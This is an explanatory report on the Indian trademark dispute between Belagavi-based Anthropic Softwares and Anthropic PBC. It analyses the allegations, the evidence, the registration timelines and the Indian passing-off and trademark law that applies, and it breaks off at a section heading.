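# The Indian trademark suit over the name Anthropic

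## Who are the two companies called Anthropic, and what is the suit about?

Anthropic Softwares Private Limited v. Anthropic PBC is a trademark suit before a commercial court in Belagavi, a city in north-west Karnataka, India. The plaintiff is a small local software company that has had the name since 2017. The defendant, founded in 2021, is the San Francisco company behind the AI model Claude. Anthropic Softwares filed the suit in January 2026, while Anthropic PBC was preparing to open an office in Bengaluru, the state capital. It wants the court to stop the American company from using the name in India. As of late October 2026, there were no reports of a ruling on the merits, so the plaintiff's claims about confusion, losses and prior rights remain allegations.

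### The company in Belagavi

Mohammad Ayyaz Mulla founded Anthropic Softwares and speaks for it publicly. Some reports spell the name Ayaz, and many drop the final "s" from "Softwares". According to The Hindu's *What's in a name?*, Mulla studied engineering in Bagalkot, Karnataka, worked for IT companies in the United States, and came home after nearly two decades in the industry to set up a research-based firm. On Public TV, Mulla said past employers included Intel, QLogic, Bell Labs, Alcatel and Symantec. Mulla told The Hindu that four friends had pooled their savings to start the company and had drawn no salaries in nine years.

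Company filings confirm a small part of this. *ANTHROPIC SOFTWARES PRIVATE LIMITED*, a Tofler profile compiled from official filings, gives the incorporation date as 6 April 2017 and lists four directors, including Mulla, who all took office that day. The paid-up capital, the money shareholders have put in for their shares, is ₹105,000, or a little over $1,100 at early 2026 exchange rates. This tiny sum is weak evidence of how much business the company does, since a software company can earn a good deal on very little share capital. Revenue would be a better measure, but Tofler shows it only to paying customers. The profile is also a few years old. It gives the company's age as seven years, and the last annual general meeting it lists was in September 2022.

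Some of the same people run a second business with the name. Infyner's *Anthropic Technologies Llp* describes a partnership registered in August 2022, at what looks like the same house number in Belagavi, with Mulla and two of the other directors as partners. By then Anthropic PBC had existed for about a year. The overlap could cause trouble for the plaintiff, because the suit is about who used the name first, and an invoice from the partnership doesn't by itself show that the company was trading.

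NDTV's *Anthropic vs Anthropic?* says Anthropic Softwares sells an AI-driven "ERP" for education (software for running an institution's administration), a platform for making money from Wi-Fi access, and a driving-safety product. It also says the company works with government bodies, educational institutions and student communities, mainly in rural and underserved areas. Mulla, the founder, has made larger claims in interviews. Reuters' *US giant Anthropic lands in legal soup over brand name in India* (2026) reports Mulla's claim that the company has thousands of educational institutions as customers, but gives no named customer, contract or sales figure to support it.

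The company's patent claims are similarly unclear. In The Federal's *'America's Anthropic has hit our brand,' says Karnataka's own Anthropic*, Mulla said the company holds three patents, two on driving safety and one on a Wi-Fi monitoring system, but told The Hindu about several patented products in education, Wi-Fi and online safety. Neither article gives a patent number, though patent offices publish their grants, so anyone could check. Even if the patents all exist, they wouldn't settle much, because a patent protects an invention and gives no right to a name. At most, a patent the company filed years ago would help to show that it was a working business using the name at that date.

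Mulla also told The Federal that the Karnataka government gave the company a cash award for QuickTunes, a product meant to prevent road accidents. NDTV's *'Our Business Is Hit'* reports the same claim, also from Mulla. The company's ownership of the domain anthropic.in is somewhat better supported, since The Federal reports it as fact and any reader can look at the site. Neither outlet reports when the company acquired the domain, and a claim of prior use depends on that date.

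The filings show that a company called Anthropic Softwares existed in Belagavi about four years before Anthropic PBC did, but not that it sold anything under that name in those years. The public has only Mulla's statements as evidence of any such sales, the award, the patents and the customer numbers until a court tests the company's evidence or somebody checks the patent register.

### Anthropic PBC's entry into India

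In October 2025 Anthropic PBC announced that it would open an office in Bengaluru in early 2026, its second in the Asia-Pacific region after Tokyo. India was already second only to the United States in consumer use of Claude. The company then hired Irina Ghose, until recently managing director of Microsoft India, to run the Indian business, and set up a local subsidiary on 29 January 2026. Companies India's *ANTHROPIC INDIA PRIVATE LIMITED* (2026) gives the subsidiary's address as Domlur, a district of Bengaluru, and its paid-up capital as ₹2.2 crore (₹22 million), roughly two hundred times that of the Belagavi company.

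The office opened on 16 February 2026, the date of Anthropic's announcement (Anthropic, 2026). In it, the company said that its run-rate revenue in India, meaning current revenue projected over a full year, had doubled since October.

Sources disagree about when this "entry" happened. Reuters reports that Mulla dated it to December 2025. NDTV's first article put the announcement of the Indian office in October 2024, a year too early. Anthropic PBC also had Indian customers before it had an Indian office, so the two companies may have been in the same market before the office opened. When Anthropic PBC announced the office, it named CRED, a large Indian company, as a firm that relied on Claude for its most critical coding work.

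The two businesses overlap most clearly in education. At the Bengaluru opening, Anthropic PBC announced work with Pratham, one of India's largest education charities, which was piloting a Claude-powered testing tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools. It also said that educational and instructional tasks made up 12% of Claude.ai use in India. A school that hears of an AI product "from Anthropic" could plausibly think of either company, provided it has heard of the one in Belagavi. That company's Wi-Fi platform and driving-safety product have no obvious counterpart in what Anthropic PBC has announced for India.

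### What the suit claims

A trademark is a sign, usually a word or a logo, that lets buyers tell one trader's goods or services from another's. An owner can register it nationally for particular classes of goods and services. Both companies would expect to register in class 9, which covers software products, and class 42, which covers technology services. Registration gives the owner an exclusive right to the mark for the goods and services it covers. Anyone else who uses the same or a deceptively similar mark for them without consent infringes that right.

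Passing off is an older wrong, and a claim for it does not require a registered trademark. A business commits it by misrepresenting itself as another business, or as connected with one. The claimant must show that it has goodwill, meaning that its name attracts customers because of the business done under it. It must also show that the other side's use of the name is likely to mislead those customers, and that this harms its business. It does not have to prove that the other side meant to deceive.

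Registering a company does not make it the owner of a trademark, but press coverage often blurs the two kinds of registration. When Mulla says that the firm registered its name in 2017, he is referring to its incorporation. He also complained to The Hindu that the American company had been able to register itself in India although an older company had the same name, which is also a matter of company registration.

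Thyagarajan's *Belagavi court refuses injunction against Anthropic PBC but issues summons*, the fullest legal account of the early stage, reports that the plaintiff alleges both passing off and trademark violation. Other accounts stress one or the other. Patel's *US-based Anthropic faces trademark battle in India* (2026) describes an infringement suit, while uday's *Court Issues Second Notice to US AI Firm*, on the local site All About Belgaum, describes a case based on passing off. The difference matters because an infringement claim depends on the trademark register, while a passing-off claim can go ahead on earlier use alone. Thyagarajan reports that Anthropic PBC has registrations in classes 9 and 42, which the Belagavi company is asking the Trade Marks Registry to cancel.

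The suit is before the Commercial Division of the District Court at Belagavi. Under the Commercial Courts Act of 2015, such courts hear business disputes above a set value, including trademark cases, on a tighter timetable than ordinary civil courts. Judges decide these cases without a jury.

### What the plaintiff wants

Anthropic Softwares is asking the court first to recognize that it used the name before Anthropic PBC did, and most of the rest of its case depends on that. It also wants the court to stop Anthropic PBC from using the name and from operating in India under it, The Hindu reports. It asked for both a permanent injunction, which would come at the end of the case, and an interim injunction, which would last only until the court decides. On 20 January, the judge declined to grant the interim injunction without first hearing Anthropic PBC.

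An order in those terms would require Anthropic PBC to withdraw the services it offers Indian customers under the name Anthropic. The name Claude doesn't appear in the reported demands, so in principle the company might comply by selling Claude in India under another corporate name. That would be odd, because the name Anthropic is on its website and contracts.

At first, Mulla's public statements were milder than this. Business Today (2026), relaying an interview with the American news site TechCrunch, reported that Mulla was open to coexistence and regarded the suit as a fallback. The tone hardened after nobody appeared for Anthropic PBC at the hearing on 16 February. Mulla told The Federal that the company would now press for an immediate injunction in the other side's absence. On 19 February, according to New India Abroad's *Original ‘Anthropic’ startup founder in India seeks govt help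 over trademark infringement*, the founder appealed to the government for help getting the brand name back. Seeking an injunction is compatible with being open to coexistence, since a small company that had an injunction would negotiate on much better terms.

The plaintiff also wants damages, but reports conflict on the amount. Business Today and The Hindu give ₹1 crore (₹10 million) or about that, while NDTV and The Federal give ₹90 lakh (₹9 million). NDTV equates ₹90 lakh with roughly $110,000, but at the February 2026 exchange rate, $110,000 was worth about ₹1 crore. It equals ₹90 lakh only at about 82 rupees to the dollar, a rate some years out of date. Most likely, someone converted a dollar figure back into rupees at an old rate and others copied the result. The Federal attributes its own dollar conversion to the petition, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because the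 conversion it gives, $10,000, is wrong by a factor of ten. ₹1 crore is the better figure until the complaint is public.

Either sum is less than half the share capital of Anthropic PBC's new Indian subsidiary, so the requested injunction is the main risk to the American company.

### Dates and places

NDTV and Business Today both date the complaint to January 2026, and the court made its first order on 20 January, so the suit cannot have been filed in February. Some accounts give a February date, probably because most of the early coverage followed from a TechCrunch report of 9 February that drew on the complaint. The legal news site Bar and Bench did not report on the January order until 12 February, according to its index page *Anthropic*.

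Business Today also calls the plaintiff a Bengaluru company, but it is based in Belagavi (formerly Belgaum), several hundred kilometres away. Anthropic PBC's subsidiary is the one in Bengaluru, so the error makes both sides appear to be based in the same city. The Hindu, citing Mulla, gave the next hearing date as 21 February, but the hearing took place on 16 February.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
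| 6 April 2017 | Mulla and three others incorporate Anthropic Softwares in Belagavi. |
| 2021 | Anthropic PBC begins in the United States. |
| October 2025 | Anthropic PBC announces plans for a Bengaluru office. |
| January 2026 | Anthropic Softwares files its suit in Belagavi. |
| 20 January 2026 | The court issues a summons and declines to grant an injunction without hearing Anthropic PBC. |
| 29 January 2026 | Anthropic PBC's Indian subsidiary comes into existence. |
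| 9 February 2026 | TechCrunch reports the suit, and Indian media take it up. |
| 16 February 2026 | Anthropic PBC opens its Bengaluru office. Nobody appears for it in Belagavi, and the court sets a new date of 9 March. |
| 18 June 2026 | Patel (2026), in *Anthropic India fights impleadment in Anthropic PBC trademark dispute*, reports that the subsidiary is resisting attempts to add it to the suit. |
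| Late October 2026 | Still no reported ruling on the merits. |

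## What harm does the Belagavi company allege, and what would prove it?

Anthropic Softwares says that people who look for it online now find the maker of Claude. In its January 2026 plaint (statement of claim), it argued that Google and AI-based platforms suggest the American company so prominently that the Indian company's name no longer appears in the suggestions and related results. In the same passage, quoted in *Belagavi court issues fresh summons to Anthropic PBC* (Pratap, 2026), it also alleged that users, customers and "stakeholders" now believe the American company "is associated with, or has replaced" the Indian one.

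Most of the harm that Mulla, the founder, has described in public comes from the company being hard to find. The law of passing off gives a remedy only where people mistake one company for another, and a company can become hard to find without any such mistake.

### What the company says has happened

Mulla told The Hindu in February 2026 that until six to eight months earlier, most online searches for "Anthropic" had led to the Belagavi company's site. Mulla said most now led to the American company, and that the Belagavi company was losing business every day. In the interview that Reuters distributed, Mulla blamed a "massive SEO push" (search engine optimization, or work to make a site rank higher in search results). Mulla also complained to NDTV of "complete invisibility".

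The claim about earlier traffic is hard to believe as stated. Anthropic PBC released Claude in March 2023, and by 2025 India was one of its biggest markets, so anthropic.com very probably outranked anthropic.in in searches for "Anthropic" alone well before mid-2025. Mulla may have meant searches for the Belagavi company's full name, or may have been searching on devices whose history favored its site.

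The Tech Outlook's *Belagavi commercial court issues fresh summons to Anthropic PBC* (2026), which recounts a video interview, adds that customers cannot reach the Belagavi company's products or customer care, and that investors are confused too. "Investors" may be a loose paraphrase of "stakeholders" in the plaint. None of the press accounts names a customer or investor who confused the two companies.

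Mulla told the news agency IANS of heavy financial losses but gave no figure, in an interview New India Abroad carried on 19 February. In March he put more emphasis on future business. Lokmat Times' *AI giant Anthropic appears before Belagavi court in brand dispute case* (2026) reports his claim that the dispute was hurting the company's brand and business prospects as it prepared to launch educational and other products in India and abroad.

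In *Claude Makers Caught Lying In Indian Court Over Trademark Issue*, published on 23 October, Ghosh (2026) reports a later allegation by Mulla that the Belagavi company repeatedly received emails meant for Anthropic PBC, despite notifications about the problem. Mulla says the emails disrupted the business and put sensitive communications at risk. Ghosh does not give the number of emails, any dates, or the recipients of the notifications. The Belagavi company owns anthropic.in, so the likely explanation is that senders typed ".in" instead of ".com".

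Mulla has been fairly consistent about when the confusion began. In remarks that Public TV carried, the founder said confusion began to increase in mid-2025 and late 2025, and grew further when Anthropic PBC announced it was entering India, which Mulla places in December. Counting back six to eight months from the interview with The Hindu gives roughly June to August 2025. These statements all come from one person in one month, so their agreement is weak corroboration, but they commit the plaintiff to a date that its records can confirm or contradict.

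If the confusion began in mid-2025, that would help the plaintiff, because a visible change after years of undisturbed trade is easier to prove than a slow decline. But it would also mean that the two companies had shared the name for about four years without any confusion that Mulla mentioned.

### What a passing-off plaintiff has to show

Indian courts took the modern test for passing off from England, where the House of Lords restated it in a 1990 case about lemon juice sold in lemon-shaped plastic bottles. The plaintiff must prove all three of goodwill, misrepresentation and damage, so a company that has lost business still loses its case if it can't prove misrepresentation.

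Goodwill has to belong to an actual business with customers. Mulla, the founder, told IANS that the company had more than 500 educational institutions as customers, while the Public TV report from the same day gives 4,400. The difference could be innocent. For example, one figure may count paying institutions and the other every institution with a registered user. But a lawyer for Anthropic PBC would certainly ask about it. The later discussion of reputations built abroad covers how much local goodwill is enough against a famous newcomer.

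The defendant must have made the misrepresentation to the plaintiff's customers or potential customers. Trading under the same name in a similar business can imply a connection even without a false statement. The court asks whether confusion is likely, so the plaintiff doesn't have to produce people who were actually fooled.

Damage can mean lost sales or harm to the company's reputation, and likely damage is enough. In *Satyam Infoway v Sifynet Solutions* (2004), the Supreme Court of India applied these rules to two internet businesses whose domain names used versions of the word "Sify". The Court reasoned that someone looking for one company could land on the other's site, fail to find the usual services there, and blame the company they had been looking for. This is the nearest Supreme Court precedent to Mulla's complaint, but in that case the plaintiff was the established business and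 its customers might have reached the defendant's site by accident, whereas most people who land on anthropic.com meant to go there.

For judging whether two marks are confusingly similar, the standard authority is *Cadila Health Care v Cadila Pharmaceuticals* (2001), a dispute over two malaria drugs called Falcigo and Falcitab. The Supreme Court listed what judges should consider:

- the kind of mark, whether a word, a label or a combination
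- how closely the marks resemble each other, including in sound and in the idea they convey
- the nature of the goods
- how similar the rival goods are in nature, character and performance
- who buys the goods, and how much care such buyers are likely to take
- how people buy or order them
- any other relevant circumstance

The weight of each factor depends on the case. Here the names are nearly identical, since both companies use the word "Anthropic" and "Softwares" only describes what one of them sells. Their goods are less similar, except in education.

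The factors about buyers probably favor Anthropic PBC when the buyer is an institution. A college that wants administration software will presumably talk to the supplier and sign a contract, so it is unlikely to buy a Claude subscription by mistake. But Mulla told IANS that students and parents use the company's apps, and a parent choosing an app on a phone takes far less care than a college's purchasing office. An app store is therefore a likely place to find any confusion that a court would recognize.

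The same evidence matters to the infringement claim. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) lists the usual requirements as a valid registration, use of the mark in trade, lack of permission, and likely confusion. Registration gives the owner a large advantage because section 29 of the Trade Marks Act requires the court to presume that confusion is likely if the defendant uses an identical mark for identical goods or services. A plaintiff that relies on passing off must prove that confusion is likely.

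### Customers, investors and lost sales

The allegation that customers can't reach the company could satisfy all three parts of the test, but only in some circumstances. Suppose a school that already uses the company's software needs help and searches for "Anthropic". It lands on a page about Claude, realizes this is the wrong company, and gives up. The school is annoyed and the Belagavi company looks unresponsive, but nobody has been deceived for more than a moment.

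Suppose a headteacher hears from a colleague that "Anthropic" makes good software for schools, searches for the name, and signs up for Claude, thinking its maker is the company the colleague meant. The Belagavi company's goodwill attracted the customer, but the shared name misled them and the defendant got the sale. Credible testimony from one such customer would help the plaintiff more than a year of traffic figures.

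The case for confusion is weaker with investors. Mulla has spoken of the founders' own savings and of government funding for one patented product, but no press report names a private investor. Someone about to invest in a company also checks who owns it, so any confusion would probably be brief. An investor who knew the two companies were separate might still refuse because the name had become a liability, which would be a real loss but not one caused by confusion. A letter from a would-be investor explaining why they backed out would show whether confusion was the reason.

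Lost sales, if the accounts confirm them, would prove damage but not its cause. Revenue can also fall because a competitor has a better product, a contract ended, or the founders are busy with a lawsuit. Mulla's other statements don't suggest a collapse. In the Public TV interview, the founder spoke of aiming for a million users for a scholarship program. To connect a fall in revenue with the name, the company would need to separate customers who found it through a web search from those who renewed a contract or came by recommendation. If online confusion caused the fall, enquiries through search should have dropped after mid-2025 while renewals held up.

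### Is a lost search ranking a misrepresentation?

Search results and chatbot answers that favor the maker of Claude probably wouldn't prove the alleged harm on their own. A search engine orders its ordinary (organic) results by estimating which pages the searcher wants. A site's owner can influence the order by writing clearer pages or attracting links, but doesn't choose it. AI chatbots answer from their training data and from pages they find on the web. When either one responds to "Anthropic" with the maker of Claude, it is usually giving people what they asked for, and Anthropic PBC has told nobody anything false about the company in Belagavi.

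Mulla came close to conceding this to Public TV: "They have taken over the internet, that is because they are more popular." If popularity explains the ranking, misrepresentation isn't needed to explain it. The "massive SEO push" doesn't change much, since any company tries to rank well for its own name. It would matter more if Anthropic PBC had written pages to catch searches for "Anthropic Softwares" or for the Belagavi company's products, but no report mentions such an allegation.

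Paid results on Google work differently because advertisers choose keywords to bid on, and their ads can appear when somebody searches for those words. SCC Online's *Google's Ads* explains that Google labels these results "Ad" to distinguish them from ordinary ones. DRS Logistics, which runs the removals firm Agarwal Packers and Movers, objected to Google letting other advertisers bid on its trademarks, and the dispute reached two judges of the Delhi High Court.

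Justice Bakhru (2023), in *Google Llc vs Drs Logistics (P) Ltd. & Ors*, held that using a trademark as a keyword counts as "use" of the mark in advertising. Oxford Law Blogs notes that the judges refused to limit "use" to when people can see the mark, so an ad can infringe even if the trademark appears nowhere in it. But the court did not treat bidding on another company's mark as infringement in itself. In a claim based on confusion, the ad has to be likely to mislead, though it may be enough that it draws in a searcher who realizes the mistake soon after clicking.

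The Delhi court showed how hard it is to prove confusion in December 2023, in an appeal between Google and the Indian travel site MakeMyTrip. Booking.com had bid to show its ads to people who searched for MakeMyTrip's name. The court found that the bidding alone was not infringement, because people who searched for one well-known travel site and saw an ad for another were unlikely to confuse the two.

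These rulings offer Anthropic Softwares little support. In the plaint, as Pratap reports it, the company objects to suggestions and search results but doesn't mention keywords. If Anthropic PBC bids on "Anthropic", it is bidding on its own name. If a company that pays to appear under a rival's trademark is liable only when the ad misleads, it would be strange to hold a company liable merely for ranking first in results it didn't buy. A Delhi judgment doesn't bind a court in Karnataka, but the court is likely to find the reasoning persuasive.

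If the court decides that using the name in India falsely implies a connection with the Belagavi company, the traffic that company lost by falling in search rankings could still help estimate the damage. Only visitors who were looking for the company would count. If 10,000 people in India search for "Anthropic" in a month and 50 of them want the Belagavi company, it has lost at most 50 visitors, however high it used to rank.

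### Reverse confusion

The allegation that Anthropic PBC seems to have "replaced" the plaintiff describes what American lawyers call reverse confusion. A newcomer becomes so much better known that people take the older business for an imitator, or assume that the newcomer has absorbed it. The older business may lose few sales at first, but it loses control over what its name means. In ordinary passing off, by contrast, customers buy from a newcomer because they mistake it for an established business. Nobody seriously suggests that Anthropic PBC is benefiting from the reputation of a small company in Belagavi.

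American courts have accepted this as a legal wrong since the 1970s. In *Big O Tire Dealers v Goodyear* (1977), a group of small dealers was already selling "Big Foot" tires when Goodyear launched a national advertising campaign for its "Bigfoot" tires. The appeal court upheld the dealers' claim, partly because a large company could otherwise take a small one's name by outspending it. Anthropic PBC now faces a claim in the United States that might raise the same issue. According to Law360's *Anthropic's Mythos Infringes Software Co.'s TM, Suit Says*, a software company called Mythos has sued Anthropic in Virginia over the name of its Mythos model.

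Indian law is less clear. There seems to be no Supreme Court ruling that adopts reverse confusion as a separate ground. The Trade Marks Act refers to confusion "on the part of the public" without specifying its direction, so an infringement claim could be based on reverse confusion. Passing off is harder to argue, because it classically involves selling one's own goods as somebody else's, and the newcomer in a reverse confusion case isn't doing that. Indian courts can often avoid this difficulty by protecting whoever used the name first.

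Foreign courts, whose rulings Indian judges may consider but need not follow, have both accepted and rejected claims based on this kind of confusion. England's Court of Appeal accepted in 2016 that it can support a claim for trademark infringement, in a case that a chain of comedy venues called The Glee Club brought over the television series *Glee*. The trial judge had rejected the chain's passing-off claim. In *Falcon Travel v Owners Abroad* (1991), a large British tour operator had entered the Irish market under the name of a small Dublin travel agency. Ireland's High Court treated the submerging of the agency's reputation as damage in itself, without proof of lost sales. *Falcon* would help Anthropic Softwares if an Indian judge chose to follow it.

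The misdirected emails fit this pattern better than the ordinary one, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who means to write to Anthropic PBC and gets the address wrong already knows which company they want. Even many such emails would show only that the address is easy to get wrong and that sorting the mail is a nuisance. An email from one of the plaintiff's customers asking whether the company now belongs to the makers of Claude would be much better evidence, as would an email accusing the company of pretending to be Anthropic PBC.

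Mulla says something like the second has already happened. According to New India Abroad, the company received a legal notice through its cloud vendor on 25 August 2025, telling it to stop using the name Anthropic and to stop all its services immediately. The company replied that it was the older of the two companies and had followed all legal procedures. Mulla says the discussion went on for about a month, and then the other side stopped communicating.

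This story supports the plaintiff most strongly, though the published account doesn't say who sent the notice. It might have been Anthropic PBC, or a contractor that looks for impostor websites and complains to their hosts. Whoever sent it evidently mistook the earlier company for the imitator. The sender wasn't a customer, so the notice doesn't prove that customers make the same mistake. But if Anthropic PBC was responsible for it, the company would have trouble arguing that the two names can coexist without confusing anyone. The notice and the reply should exist in writing, and the cloud vendor could confirm them.

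### Anthropic PBC's answer, and the records that would test it

According to Ghosh, Anthropic PBC replies that the alleged customer confusion has not been demonstrated, which is correct on the public evidence. But the plaintiff only has to show that confusion is likely, and the fact that both are software companies with the same name gives that claim some support. Denying even that confusion is likely could be awkward for Anthropic PBC, which has its own trademark registrations in India and will presumably want to argue someday that another company's use of "Anthropic" is confusing.

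The longer the two companies trade side by side, the more the lack of examples will count against the plaintiff. It could respond with witnesses from schools and colleges, and with the emails themselves, including the headers that record when each one arrived and from where. Invoices and monthly accounts from before and after mid-2025 would show whether business fell. Mulla told IANS that the company received a government order in 2021, and the paperwork for it would be particularly useful evidence of goodwill because a government office should hold a copy. App store records would help for a similar reason, since Google dates the downloads and reviews. For electronic records, Indian evidence law generally requires a certificate explaining how the copy was made, so screenshots of search results won't be enough by themselves.

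The traffic data may be the most urgent evidence to preserve. Google's Search Console, which shows site owners which searches brought people to their site, keeps only 16 months of records. When the company sued in January 2026, those records would have gone back to September 2024, long before the confusion began, by Mulla's account. By late October 2026 they went back only to about the end of June 2025. Unless someone saved a copy, the best evidence of the site's traffic before the confusion may already be gone.

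## Who has the better right to the name, the earlier user or the registered owner?

Under Indian law, the business that used a name first generally has a better right to it than the one that registered it first, which is why old invoices and app records matter so much. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the Indian firm Anand and Anand, calls India a "first-to-use country". If Anthropic Softwares can prove that it has traded under the name since 2017, Anthropic PBC's trademark registrations won't defeat its claim. If it can't, those registrations could put Anthropic Softwares' own right to the name at risk.

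### What each side has on the register

The plaintiff sought to register the name later than Anthropic PBC, which already had registrations in classes 9 and 42. According to uday, in *Belagavi Firm Gets Trademark Registrar’s Backing in ‘Anthropic’ Name Dispute*, the plaintiff applied in class 42 (technology services) on 18 October 2025, and sources inside the company said the Registrar of Trade Marks accepted the application on 19 February 2026.

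| | Anthropic Softwares | Anthropic PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 42 | 9 and 42 |
| Application number | Not reported | Not reported |
| Filing date | 18 October 2025 | Not reported |
| Claimed first use | 2017, by its public account | Not reported for India |
| Status | Accepted, according to company sources | Registered, in 2021 according to uday |

The Trade Marks Registry publishes these details online, but the press has left most of them out. The 2021 date given for Anthropic PBC's Indian registration is probably too early. Justia's *Anthropic, PBC Trademarks* lists several American applications, all dated 16 June 2023. TrademarkDir's *ANTHROPIC Trademark* lists another, dated 3 November 2023, in which the company gave 1 December 2021 as its first use of the mark. Companies usually protect a name at home before protecting it abroad, though some file abroad first to keep their plans quiet.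 If the Indian applications followed the American ones, they probably date from June 2023 at the earliest. Anthropic PBC was founded in 2021, so somebody may have confused the founding with the registration.

The date of the plaintiff's trademark application can't help it show that it came first. Supreme Today AI's *Belagavi Court Refuses Ex-Parte Injunction Against Anthropic in Trademark Suit, Issues Summons* mentions a newspaper article of 9 October about Anthropic PBC's first Indian office, which the plaintiff put before the court. The plaintiff applied for its trademark nine days after that article. The American company's arrival very likely prompted the application, though there is nothing improper about that.

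The plaintiff's application also covers only part of its business. It is in class 42, which includes software that customers use online, but some of the plaintiff's products are phone apps, and downloadable apps fall in class 9. No report mentions a class 9 application.

### Did the plaintiff have a registered trademark when it sued?

In the order of 20 January, as quoted by Supreme Today AI, the judge referred to "the registered trade mark of the plaintiff". But the company's only reported application was then three months old, and the Registrar had not yet accepted it. Either the company has a registration that nobody has reported, or the judge was wrong to call the mark registered.

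A second registration is possible, perhaps for a logo, but it would be surprising. Mulla, the founder, told reporters in February that the company had focused on developing products rather than trademark formalities, and uday treated the acceptance as a turning point in the dispute. Neither fits a company that already owned a registration for the name. The order calls the plaintiff the holder of a registered trademark, but the judge had heard only the plaintiff and probably took the phrase from its papers, where it may have referred to the registered company name. Supreme Today AI repeats the description, but seems to have taken it from the order, so it isn't independent evidence.

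Under section 27(1) of the Trade Marks Act 1999, nobody can sue for infringement of an unregistered trademark. If the plaintiff had no registration in January, its only sound claim was for passing off, even if its lawyers called it infringement. Once it had a registration, it could ask the court for permission to add an infringement claim. The judge's phrase wouldn't prevent Anthropic PBC from asking to see the registration certificate.

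Anthropic PBC may have already done something like that. Ghosh reports that it has questioned the local company's "trademark registration timeline", but gives no details. Its argument is presumably that the plaintiff applied only after Anthropic PBC had registered the name and announced an Indian office. The reported dates support this. It would be a good defence to an infringement claim, but not to a passing-off claim, which depends on when each company traded.

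### Why acceptance was not a victory

An examiner at the registry first checks whether a word is distinctive enough to serve as a trademark and whether it conflicts with an earlier mark. The applicant can answer any objections with arguments or evidence. Acceptance by the Registrar means that the office has no remaining objection of its own.

The Registrar then advertises the mark in the Trade Marks Journal, and anyone has four months to oppose it. If someone does, the applicant must file a reply, called a counter-statement, within two months or lose the application. Both sides then file evidence, and the Registrar hears them. The mark goes on the register only if nobody opposes it or the opposition fails. A registration counts from the date of the application, so the plaintiff's would take effect from 18 October 2025.

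The early stages alone can take years. A judgment of the Delhi High Court (2026) concerns the mark AiC ARUN, which dates from January 2007 but did not appear in the Journal until January 2010.

In February 2026 the Belagavi company gained no right to stop anyone from using the name. The Registrar had examined only the company's side and had left Anthropic PBC's registrations in place. The Registrar can also withdraw a mistaken acceptance until the mark is registered. The Registrar's decisions do not bind the court in Belagavi, which has to decide, on evidence that both sides can challenge, who used the name first.

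The acceptance still helps the plaintiff. An examiner who finds the same word already on the register in the same class would normally object. Chambers lists several ways to overcome such an objection, including the earlier owner's consent and evidence of honest use alongside the earlier mark. According to uday, the Registrar accepted this application without conditions, reportedly after considering evidence of prior commercial use. If that is right, the plaintiff has some documents to support its claim of prior use, and at least one official found them sufficient at this stage.

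If the registry advertised the mark promptly, the four-month opposition period ended in the summer of 2026. By late October there were no reports that the plaintiff had obtained its registration, and since it had publicized the acceptance of its application, it would surely have publicized the registration too. Most likely, Anthropic PBC has opposed the application or the registry was slow to advertise it.

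### Why the company's name is not a trademark

When Mulla incorporated Anthropic Softwares in 2017, the companies registry checked whether its name was too close to another company's, but not whether it had customers. Incorporation did not give the company an exclusive right to sell software under the name.

New India Abroad reports that Mulla also enrolled the business in two government programs in 2017, Startup India and Startup Karnataka. The enrollment papers might describe what the company planned to sell, but they would not show that it sold anything.

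Mulla's complaint about the American firm's company registration has some basis, since the Companies Act 2013 forbids a new company from taking a name that too closely resembles an existing one. But under rules that the government rewrote in 2019, officials object only if the names are the same after ignoring differences such as "Private Limited", plurals, spacing, word order and an added place name. "Anthropic Softwares" contains a word that "Anthropic India" does not, so both names can be registered.

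A separate rule treats a company name as undesirable if it contains a trademark that someone else has registered or applied for, unless that person consents. This gave the Belagavi company a better objection, because its trademark application was pending when Anthropic India was formed on 29 January 2026. Anthropic India could reply that it had the consent of its parent, which had already registered the same word.

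The plaintiff can still complain to the central government, which can order a company to change its name. An owner of a registered trademark can complain too, but only within three years of the other company's incorporation, which for Anthropic India means until January 2029. Anthropic PBC can't complain as a trademark owner about the Belagavi company's name, because the three years ended in April 2020, before Anthropic PBC was founded. A successful complaint against Anthropic India would change only the subsidiary's corporate name, and its parent could go on selling Claude in India as Anthropic.

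### How the Trade Marks Act ranks use and registration

Registration gives the owner an exclusive right only if the registration is valid, and that right is subject to the rest of the Act. Two exceptions in the Act could help the Belagavi company.

First, section 34 protects an earlier user from a registered owner. The earlier user must have used the mark continuously since before the owner's first use or registration date, whichever is earlier. For example, if the owner began trading in 2023 but its registration dates from 2021, the earlier user needs continuous use from before 2021. The section also prevents the Registrar from refusing the earlier user's application merely because the later user registered first, which may be how the plaintiff's application succeeded.

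Section 34 is only a defense. It would stop Anthropic PBC from using its registrations to block the Belagavi company's existing use of the name, but it wouldn't stop Anthropic PBC from using the name itself. It also applies only to the goods or services for which the earlier user has used the mark. Years of selling school administration software under the name wouldn't entitle the Belagavi company to launch a general-purpose chatbot called Anthropic.

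The plaintiff needs section 27(2) to stop Anthropic PBC. Under that section, nothing else in the Act affects the right to sue for passing off, so a defendant can't defeat a passing-off claim merely by producing a registration certificate.

If both companies have registered identical or very similar marks, then under section 28(3) neither has an exclusive right against the other merely because its mark is registered, though each can still enforce its mark against everyone else. Under section 30(2)(e), a business also doesn't infringe another's registered mark by using its own registered mark within the terms of its registration. Their remaining claim against each other is for passing off, where priority depends on use.

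The Supreme Court of India confirmed this in *Syed Mohideen v Sulochana Bai* (2016). Bai's family had long sold halwa, a sweet, in Tirunelveli, Tamil Nadu, under the name Iruttukadai ("dark shop"). Mohideen had registered a longer version of the name and argued that one registered owner can't sue another for infringement. The Court agreed about infringement but ruled for Bai because a prior user can bring a passing-off claim even against a registered owner. It reasoned that registration recognizes rights a business has already earned by trading, rather than creating them.

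The Belagavi court has to follow that ruling, and it is the plaintiff's best authority. But Bai's family shop had been famous locally for generations, so there was little doubt that it came first and that its name had goodwill. The Belagavi company first has to prove both points.

In another Supreme Court case, *Neon Laboratories v Medical Technologies* (2016), Neon had applied to register the drug name ROFOL in 1992 but sold nothing under it until 2004. Medical Technologies had been selling a similar drug as PROFOL since 1998. The Court left in place an interim injunction against Neon, even though Neon's registration dated from 1992. So an early registration date may count for little if the owner wasn't trading. That would help the plaintiff if Anthropic PBC registered in 2021 but had no Indian customers until some years later. Anthropic PBC might reply that its reputation had already reached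 India from abroad.

### What would count as use since 2017?

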